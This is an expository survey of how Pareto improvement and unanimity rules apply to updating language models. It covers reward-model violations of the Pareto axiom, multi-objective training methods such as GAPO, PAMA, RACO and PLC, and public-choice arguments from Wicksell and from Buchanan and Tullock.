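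By this calculation, noise alone could produce more disagreement than Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref. This weakens their conclusion that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than noise, although the calculation is crude because it ignores ties and the memory study used different prompts and people. Zhang and colleagues showed that disputed responses usually differ in some way that people could reasonably care about, such as length. But someone with no firm view about length might choose the long response one day and the short one another day. Researchers would need to ask each person about the same pair several times to tell stable disagreement from indecision.

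Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person makes only one comparison, an even split can mean either that nobody cares which response they get or that half the people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Switching from one response to the other harms nobody in the first case and half the people in the second. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart.

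### One response and a whole policy

A person's gains and losses over many prompts partly cancel, as they do on questions that have right answers. A model's *policy* is how it responds to all prompts. Halpern and colleagues compare two policies by drawing a prompt at random, taking a response from each policy and finding the probability that a random person prefers the new policy's response. Repeating the calculation for each person separately shows who gains, at least if every prompt matters equally.

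Suppose ten people each prefer the new model's response on 60% of prompts, independently of one another. The chance that all ten prefer it on a given prompt is only 0.6%. Over a thousand prompts, however, each person will almost certainly prefer the new model's response more often than the old one's. If each person's score is the share of prompts on which they prefer a model's response, the update is a Pareto improvement for the ten people, even though they almost never all agree on a single prompt.

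But losses can follow a pattern, as they did for users who specialise in one subject. If an update makes every response longer, someone who prefers short ones will repeatedly get responses they like less. This is a realistic problem, because length was the most common cause of disagreement in both collections that Zhang and colleagues studied. Some prompts also matter far more than others. A user may not accept ten slightly better recipes in exchange for one worse answer about a medicine.

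Differences in what people care about can also make an update easier to accept. Suppose one user mainly wants more detailed medical answers, another mainly wants poems that rhyme, and each mildly dislikes the change the other wants. Either change alone would leave one of them worse off, but an update that makes both changes can leave both better off.

### Statements that a divided group accepts

A new response can sometimes satisfy people who disagree about the existing ones. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) tested this with groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom, who wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model used the opinions to write 16 possible consensus statements. A reward model then used each person's opinion to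 predict how much they would agree with each statement, and the system chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement.

In about half the rounds of the main test, at least one person disagreed with the rest about the original proposal. In 40.8% of these divided rounds, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The same fine-tuned model did so in 31.9% without the selection step, and models that were only prompted did so in 32% to 34%. Participants preferred their favourite generated statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time, although nobody had written those opinions to win general agreement.

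The statements reflected what the group had written. When the system left out someone's opinion, that person agreed with the statement about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, than people whose opinions it had included. But choosing statements to please the least satisfied person rather than to raise the average made no reliable difference.

One group discussed whether to ban smoking at home. Three people agreed with the statement, which supported a ban in public places but not at home. The fourth, who wanted a ban everywhere, somewhat disagreed. A statement can avoid a dispute by changing the subject or leaving out details, but a yes-or-no decision has to favor one side. Even if everyone agrees with a statement, it may not be a Pareto improvement, because someone may still prefer what they had before.

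A later system, the Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), lets participants criticise a statement and then revises it. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it outperformed human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Its first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minority views extra weight. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, but argues that approval is not enough and that people must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents their views. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues that, instead of seeking a single statement, chooses several that together represent a group's opinions in proportion.

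### When training reverses a unanimous choice

A reward model can rank two responses wrongly even when everyone agrees on which is better. In voting theory, the *Pareto axiom* requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. If a reward model breaks this rule, training can push the language model towards the response that everyone likes less, and switching to the other response would be a Pareto improvement.

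The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the axiom when it has enough data and can give each response its own score. Halpern and colleagues explain that it then ranks responses by their chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. If everyone prefers A to B, then A beats B and every alternative that B beats, so A gets the higher score.

Real reward models have to score responses outside their training data, so they calculate the score from features of the response. A linear reward model gives a response with features *x* the score θ·*x*, using the same weights θ for all responses. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that training such a model can violate the Pareto axiom, even with complete rankings from every person. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and a broad family of other convex losses.

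Their construction uses six responses, two features and two groups of people. In this numerical version, 70% of people score responses with the weights (1, 3), and the other 30% use (−1, 0). The last column shows the approximate scores from Bradley–Terry training.

| Response | Features | Larger group's score | Smaller group's score | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 1.15 |
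| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 4.99 | −1.99 | 1.15 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.58 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 3.99 | −0.99 | 0.57 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.006 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the trained model ranks c higher. Its weights are about (0.57, 0.01), so it favors answers with more of the first feature, and c′ has slightly less of it than c. The model would rank c′ above c only if the second weight were more than twice the first. The score gap between b and c would then be more than three times the gap between a and b, although people split 70 to 30 on both pairs, so the model would fit the larger comparisons much worse. Reversing c and c′ barely raises the loss because their scores are so close. The loss on that pair is 0.696, compared with 0.693 for a tie.

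In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) describe this as a limited budget. When people disagree, large score differences increase the loss, so training can't increase all the weights until every unanimous pair is ranked correctly. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different responses, get most of the budget. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations can still occur with two more flexible kinds of model, polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks.

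### How often it happens, and how to prevent it

These proofs show only that violations can occur. Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often they do, using rankings from the Habermas Machine study. They sampled 500 questions with four statements each and represented every statement by 768 features. A linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous pairs and 22.7% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed.

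Their alternative is a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. For every pair on which all or most people agree, it requires the preferred statement to score higher by a small margin. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can satisfy all three preferences, so the method drops some majority pairs but never a unanimous one. It allows small corrections to individual scores and adds a penalty for each pair that the weights alone would rank wrongly. Scoring new statements requires only the weights.

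These weights reversed 0.4% of the unanimous pairs and 1.7% of the majority pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same rankings they used to find the weights, so the improvement may be smaller on new statements. They also use Gordan's theorem, which was used earlier to determine when a common descent direction exists, to check whether any linear reward can rank all the required pairs correctly.

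Ge and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which builds a ranking from the top down, favouring responses that win the most majority contests. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous choice, and it is guaranteed to work if each person's ranking fits a linear reward. Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the usual training and change the data. They prove that linear rewards satisfy the axiom if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length. A developer can rescale the comparisons to equal length, but real data are unlikely to cover every direction evenly.

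In the Habermas Machine data, the reward model reversed a unanimous choice in only about 0.6% of all the pairs analysed, while people disagreed on about three-quarters. Better training rules could recover those few improvements that everyone wanted, but they can't make people agree on the disputed pairs. Unanimity may be more common when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, replace human voters. Hollender and Kraiczy consider that case, in which a violation means that a response can be worse by every principle and still get a higher reward.

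## Requiring every party to gain before the model changes

Unanimity rules, under which a change passes only if no party objects, come from public finance. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass it only with near-unanimous support. If a project is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost leaves everyone better off. Persistent opposition therefore suggests that the project isn't worth its cost or that the proposed taxes fall on the wrong people.

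A unanimity rule is stricter than the Pareto axiom for reward models, because it also blocks every change that somebody opposes.

### What unanimity protects and what it costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compare voting rules by two kinds of cost. One kind, external costs, consists of the losses a person expects from decisions others make against their wishes. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, these costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must, because each person can then block anything harmful. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains the appeal of unanimity by comparing it to a market, where a trade happens only if both sides want it.

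The second kind of cost is the effort of reaching a decision, which grows with the share of people who have to agree. Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that if only this effort mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship. A person choosing a rule in advance should want the one with the lowest total cost.

Suppose that when a share *s* of the parties must agree, external costs are 100(1 − *s*)² and decision costs are 25*s*². The total is lowest, at 20, when 80% must agree, compared with about 31 under a bare majority and 25 under unanimity. If decision costs were a quarter as high, the share that minimizes the total would rise to about 94%.

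For model updates, decision costs include finding an update that everyone accepts, testing it for each party and going without the improvement in the meantime. Developers can automate the search, which makes near-unanimity more attractive for software than for legislation, but each added party requires more testing.

Requiring every group's consent also makes decisions harder to reach, because any group can hold out for more. Suppose an update would raise the scores of ten language groups by three points each. Any one group could refuse to consent until the developer promised it more training data next time. If all ten do this, the update may never happen, even though it would have helped them all. A developer can limit such bargaining by using test scores instead of votes to decide, but the groups may then argue over the tests.

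Unanimity also favours the status quo. Suppose a model scores 90 for English speakers and 50 for Yoruba speakers, and an update would change these scores to 89 and 75. English speakers can veto it, even though their lead may only reflect how much English text is online. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat a failure to act together as a loss in its own right, because people miss out on the benefits of acting. On a related point, Wicksell thought that consent could make taxes just only if the existing distribution of property and income was already just.

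### A veto at every training step

A developer can apply a unanimity rule to each training step or to the finished update. Nobody uses the hundreds of intermediate models, so a loss at one step doesn't harm users if later steps reverse it. But applying the rule at each step requires no votes, because the developer can tell from the gradients who would gain. The basic method is multiple-gradient descent, which steps against the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Three recent methods adapt it, or a close relative, to language models.

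Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, divides each objective's gradient by its length raised to a power *p*, then finds the shortest weighted average of the results. For small steps, the objectives then improve in proportion to their gradients' lengths raised to the same power, so the party with more left to gain improves faster. In the earlier example with two parameters, the second gradient was three times as long as the first. The ordinary method lowers both losses by 0.65 per unit of distance. GAPO lowers loss 1 by 0.45 and loss 2 by 1.34 with *p* = 1, and by 0.22 and 1.95 with *p* = 2.

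Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to be more helpful and less harmful. The table shows average scores from the reward models used in training, and the share of responses those models classified as harmless.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
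| Ordinary multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, *p* = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, *p* = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Training on one objective badly damaged the other, while all three joint methods improved both. Fast RL, which adjusts the weights on the two rewards during training, reached 6.93 and 6.08 without requiring a shared direction. The starting model had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so it probably had plenty of room to improve at both, like the unfinished models discussed earlier.

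GAPO saves memory by computing the separate gradients only for the model's last layer, so the proof that every objective improves doesn't cover the rest of the network. A version of GAPO that lets users choose the weights has no such guarantee. In the example, if party 2 had 80% of the weight, this version's step would raise loss 1 by 0.40 per unit of distance.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method that avoids separate gradients. It uses each response's advantage for each objective, which is how much better the response scores than expected. PAMA first replaces negative advantages with zero, then finds the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero. This average is the smallest advantage if all are positive, and zero otherwise. Each objective therefore has something close to a veto, since training makes a response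 more likely only if it scores better than expected on every objective, and the smallest advantage limits the size of the increase.

The rule can be too strict if training applies it to one response at a time. Suppose a response to one prompt has advantages of 3 and −1 for two objectives, and a response to another prompt has −1 and 3. Making both responses more likely would help both objectives, but PAMA would reinforce neither. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the averaging over responses, where this problem arises.

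The PAMA experiments used models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters and paired length with positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. PAMA did better than a fixed weighted sum on both objectives in the sentiment and harmlessness tests. In the humour test, the weighted sum also increased length but did little for humour. An approximate version of multiple-gradient descent, a method designed to improve every objective, made both humour and length worse. A veto rule is easier to satisfy with two objectives than with more, since each added objective is another chance to block a response.

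### Respecting chosen weights

The third method, RACO, drops the strict veto. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the weighted average gradient *g*₀, using weights the user chose. To push the step towards the objective that is doing worst, they add a correction of length *c*|*g*₀|, where *c* is below 1. They also stop the correction from giving any objective more than its chosen weight, because the unrestricted version sometimes favoured an objective the user cared little about.

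With equal weights and *c* = 0.4, a RACO step in the two-parameter example lowers loss 1 by 0.09 and loss 2 by 2.23 per unit of distance. A step against the plain average gradient raises loss 1 by 0.32. If party 1 has only 20% of the weight, RACO also raises loss 1, by 0.17. Chen and colleagues prove that RACO training settles at points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, as scalarization does. RACO's correction changes the path training takes and possibly which of these points it reaches.

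The tests of RACO used about 93,000 pairs of summaries, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. RACO generally improved both objectives, while the two rival methods tended to improve the more heavily weighted one at the other's expense.

The measure explains this result, which is surprising with so much conflict. For each pair, an objective's score is σ(*a* − *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and *a* and *b* are the model's log-probabilities for the summary that the objective prefers and for the other summary. When the objectives prefer opposite summaries, their scores add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Any joint gain must therefore come from the other 40% of pairs.

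RACO's results for safety were more mixed. Chen and colleagues weighted helpfulness and harmlessness equally and compared RACO with two other methods on four models, using GPT-5.1 as the judge. RACO's responses won 47% to 71% of the time across the eight comparisons, and less than half the time in three of them.

### Whether strict improvement stops too early

Training that never lets an objective get worse can stop at a poor model when reaching a better one requires making some objective temporarily worse. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) make this objection to GAPO and similar methods in *Beyond Compromise*. Their alternative, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), lets one objective get worse if the others gain enough.

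For each response, PLC calculates the weighted advantage *S* of all objectives except *k*. If objective *k* has a negative advantage and *S* is at least zero, it multiplies *k*'s advantage by

2 / (1 + e^(*S*/τ)),

where a small τ makes the cutoff sharp. When *S* is zero the factor is 1 and the penalty counts in full. With τ = 0.05, one of the two best settings they tried, the factor is practically zero once *S* reaches 1.

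The table shows the results of applying three rules to invented responses, with two equally weighted objectives. A positive result makes the model more likely to produce the response, and a negative result makes it less likely.

| Advantages of the response | Weighted sum | PAMA | PLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 and −0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

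The last row shows a weakness in PLC. The factor depends on how much the other objectives gain, but not on how much objective *k* loses. With two objectives, PLC can therefore reinforce a response that lowers one far more than it raises the other.

Tan and colleagues define the kind of trap they want to escape as a stationary point with a large "latent coalition surplus". Let *J*ₖ be objective *k*, with higher values better, and let *w*ₖ be its weight. The surplus for *k* is the fastest weighted gain that the other objectives could make by moving in a direction that lowers *J*ₖ:

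*S*ₖ = max Σ *w*ⱼ ∇*J*ⱼ·*d*, summing over all *j* except *k*,

where *d* has length at most 1 and ∇*J*ₖ·*d* < 0. At a stationary point, the weighted gradients add up to zero. The other objectives' gradients must then add up to −*w*ₖ∇*J*ₖ, and the best direction for them is directly against ∇*J*ₖ. So the surplus is

*S*ₖ = *w*ₖ|∇*J*ₖ|.

It equals the weight of the excluded objective times the length of its gradient. A large value means that *k* conflicts strongly with the others, which also happens at many true optima.

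For example, let *J*₁ = −(*x* + 1)² and *J*₂ = −(*x* − 1)², with equal weights. At *x* = 0 the slopes are −2 and 2, so each surplus is 1. This point is Pareto-optimal, because any move towards one party's best point is a move away from the other's. The scores, slopes and surpluses at *x* = 0 were the same in the earlier example, where a distant point was better for both parties, so the surplus doesn't show whether such a point exists.

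The endpoint that Tan and colleagues call a consensus has a similar problem. It requires every surplus to be small, so each objective must have either almost no weight or almost nothing to gain from a small change. Two groups that want opposite answers usually can't both meet this condition.

PLC scored higher than GAPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness when each was used to train Llama-3.1-8B for those objectives. A separate language model scored the responses. PLC received 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, an average of 7.49, while GAPO received 5.18 and 8.87, an average of 7.03. The gap was similar for a smaller model. Replacing the GAPO model with the PLC model would therefore be a Pareto improvement on average.

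This is weaker evidence for the theory than for the method. A model trained on only one of the two objectives averaged 7.13, also higher than GAPO, which suggests that GAPO was a weak baseline in this set-up. Better final scores also don't show that training escaped a point where a strict method would get stuck. Showing that would require a run in which one objective fell and both later rose above their earlier levels, while a strict method starting from the same point made no progress.

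The basic objection is still sound. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, every round of training lowered at least one skill, but the final model was better than the original at all four skills. A developer can benefit from allowing such temporary losses by comparing only the finished model with the old one.

### Voting on the finished update

In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, O'Hare (2026) tested what happens when parties vote on finished changes. In his setting, several organisations apply the same published rule, such as a voltage limit for electronic parts in spacecraft. Each has private test records that show where the rule is wrong for its own parts, and none will share them. When they vote, each judges a proposed change by its own records.

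When two of three votes were enough, an edit that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it didn't affect. Two parties with opposite corrections could also win in turn, so the rule switched back and forth.

Unanimity had different problems. In simulations where some records contained errors, a mistaken party blocked a correct fix in 32 of 200 cases. In another test, two parties' evidence conflicted, and the only limit that all three accepted changed decisions in a range where one party had no records. A veto protects a party only from harms that show up in its own data, so this limit passed even though it broke as many decisions as it fixed.

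Votes can also reveal private information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated that party's private limit at about 37, when it was 38. Publishing only the vote total did not always prevent this.

O'Hare found that the conflicts disappeared when a veto stood only if an independent laboratory remeasured the disputed cases and confirmed it. But the simulated laboratory always gave the right answer, so this was bound to work. All the voting data are synthetic, so the experiments show that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen among real organisations. O'Hare works at DreamLab AI Consulting and describes its existing software as a possible basis for a real system.

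### Letting each party change only its own cases

O'Hare's alternative avoids votes by preventing one party's edit from affecting another party's cases. It starts with a small neural network that reproduces the published rule exactly. A party may then declare an exception in a fixed format, naming the part, the conditions and the new limit. A neutral body turns the declaration into changes to network units reserved for that party. If *k* is the part, the new decision is

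accept if the published rule accepts and the input is outside the exception declared for *k*.

An exception for one part can't change the decision for any other part. The neutral body can also withdraw the exception later and restore the previous network exactly.

For example, the published rule allows a power transistor rated at 90 volts to be used at 80% of its rating, or 72 volts. But a public report describes one set of radiation tests in which the parts failed a little above 65 volts. The declaration lowers the limit to 65 volts for that transistor under those conditions and doesn't change the limit for any other part.

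In synthetic tests with three parties and 30 records each, these exceptions raised accuracy from 91.7% to 96.6%. The task was easier because the system could express all the true exceptions. An edit can't harm the other parties, but it can harm the party that makes it. When 10% of the records were wrong, about 18% of the proposed exceptions made the proposing party's decisions less accurate.

Confinement also wastes shared evidence. When the same exception applied to all three parties, a large network trained on their pooled records was 1.2 points more accurate, and another pooled method was 2.4 points more accurate. The system can only make the published rule stricter, so a party can't act on evidence that a limit is too cautious. O'Hare concedes that a plain table of exceptions next to the rule would make the same decisions as the network.

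Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes collective unanimity, where the whole group must authorise every action, from individual unanimity, where any number of people who agree may go ahead. Confined edits are closer to individual unanimity, and they suit cases that clearly belong to one party. Language model users rarely have such cases because they ask about the same subjects and often type the same words. Bias bounties also confine each update to one group, but they need repairs because their groups overlap.

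### Four ways to relax the rule

In an invented example, a developer has two possible updates to a model that serves three parties. If the developer makes both updates, their effects add up.

| Model | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Update 1 | 64 | 63 | 39 |
| Update 2 | 58 | 61 | 46 |
| Both updates | 62 | 64 | 45 |

A strict unanimity rule rejects both updates when they are considered separately, because update 1 harms C and update 2 harms A. A tolerance of one point allows update 1, but C, already the worst-served party, loses a point. Such losses can add up over several updates.

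A developer can use *compensation*, combining updates so that a gain from one makes up for a party's loss from another. The package is then a Pareto improvement, so the parties should accept it even though someone would oppose each update on its own. Wicksell's proposal to vote on spending and taxes together used the same principle. The developer could also pay the losers, for example by lowering their prices. Unlike the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, this requires actual payment, which gives people a reason to exaggerate their losses.

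A package can also include updates made over time. According to the Fraser Institute, Buchanan thought people would unanimously accept a constitution that allows later decisions without unanimity, because they know that agreeing on everything is impractical. Suppose each update has an 80% chance of raising a party's score by two points and a 20% chance of lowering it by three, independently of the other updates. After 20 updates, the party has a 99% chance of being no worse off than when it started, even though there is only about a 1% chance that none of the updates lowers its score.

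This arrangement doesn't protect every party at every moment, and it relies on losses falling on different parties at different times. A group whose interests always conflict with the majority's would keep losing. If its members can foresee that, they have no reason to accept the arrangement.

### Putting the worst-off group first

Max-min alignment drops the comparison with the old model. MaxMin-RLHF, by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, trains a separate reward model for each group and then looks for the policy π that maximizes

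min over groups *u* of [average reward for *u* − β × (KL divergence of π from the starting model)].

The second term keeps the new model close to the starting one. In the invented example, a max-min rule would pick update 2 because it raises C's score to 46, even though making both updates would harm nobody and leave C only one point below that. Max-min does not protect groups above the minimum.

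MaxMin-RLHF can also serve the worst-off group badly. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested it on film reviews, with a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred short ones. The minority's results got close to the majority's only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data, because with less data its reward model was too inaccurate. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore gave all the groups' reward models a shared layer that learns from everyone's choices, with only a few weights specific to each group. This improved the win rate over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%.

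Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult. Reward models learn from comparisons, so adding five points to every score in one group would not change any of the choices the model predicts for that group. But it could change which group has the lowest average score, and therefore whose interests the training favours.

A small change to the goal restores the protection that max-min lacks. Instead of the lowest score, the developer can maximize the smallest gain over the old model:

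max over models *M* of min over parties *i* of [*s*ᵢ(*M*) − *s*ᵢ(old model)].

Keeping the old model gives every party a gain of zero, so the best available minimum gain can't be negative, and the chosen model harms nobody if the scores are accurate. In the example, this rule picks both updates, with a minimum gain of two points. Adding a constant to a group's scores no longer changes the choice, but the rule brings back the advantage of whoever the old model favoured.

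### Different policies for different groups

The developer could also give each party a different model. In the example, A could use the model with update 1, C the one with update 2 and B the one with both. Their scores would be 64, 46 and 64, each at least as high as that party would get from any other model in the table.

Requiring every group to gain is harder when people belong to several groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses that case with a method called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). For a fixed prompt with several possible responses, GLHF keeps a separate set of response probabilities for each group. A user in three groups gets a weighted average of those groups' probabilities. During training, each person compares two responses, and the method updates the probabilities for every group that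 includes that person.

Brodkey and colleagues measure success by *distortion*, which is the average benefit a group would get from the best fixed set of response probabilities, divided by the benefit it actually gets. A value of 1 means that the group does as well as it could with one policy for all its members. They assume that the chance of choosing one response over another follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in benefit multiplied by β. With enough data, the distortion for every group is then at most

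(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

If benefits range from 0 to 1 and β is 1, people choose the best response over the worst 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. If β is 4, they do so 98% of the time, but the limit rises to 2.07. More consistent choices weaken the guarantee because they reveal less about how strong each preference is.

The required number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. For the same precision, a group that makes up 2% of users needs about 25 times as many total comparisons as one that makes up half.

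Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and expertise. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers measured the benefit with other people's ratings. The table shows the average distortion of whichever group did worst.

| Method | Worst group's distortion |
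|---|---|
| GLHF with all six groups | 1.08 |
| Choosing a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

Nash learning looks for a single set of response probabilities that no alternative beats in comparisons across the whole population. Both methods that served everyone the same way raised the average benefit compared with random choice but lowered it for several groups. GLHF with six groups had the lowest distortion in every group, so replacing any of the other three policies with it would have been a Pareto improvement for these groups, at least on the estimated averages. In a second test, which used ratings generated by a language model, the worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning.

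The guarantee is relative to each group's own best fixed policy, not the model the group already has. If the old model served a group almost perfectly, GLHF could leave that group slightly worse off and still satisfy the guarantee. A developer could prevent this by letting the group keep the old model, much as the systems described earlier choose between an expert and an ordinary model for each group.

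Like bias bounties, group-specific policies work only if the developer knows which groups each user belongs to. They also can't settle disputes about safety, because a group that wants the model to refuse questions about poisons wants it to refuse them for everyone.
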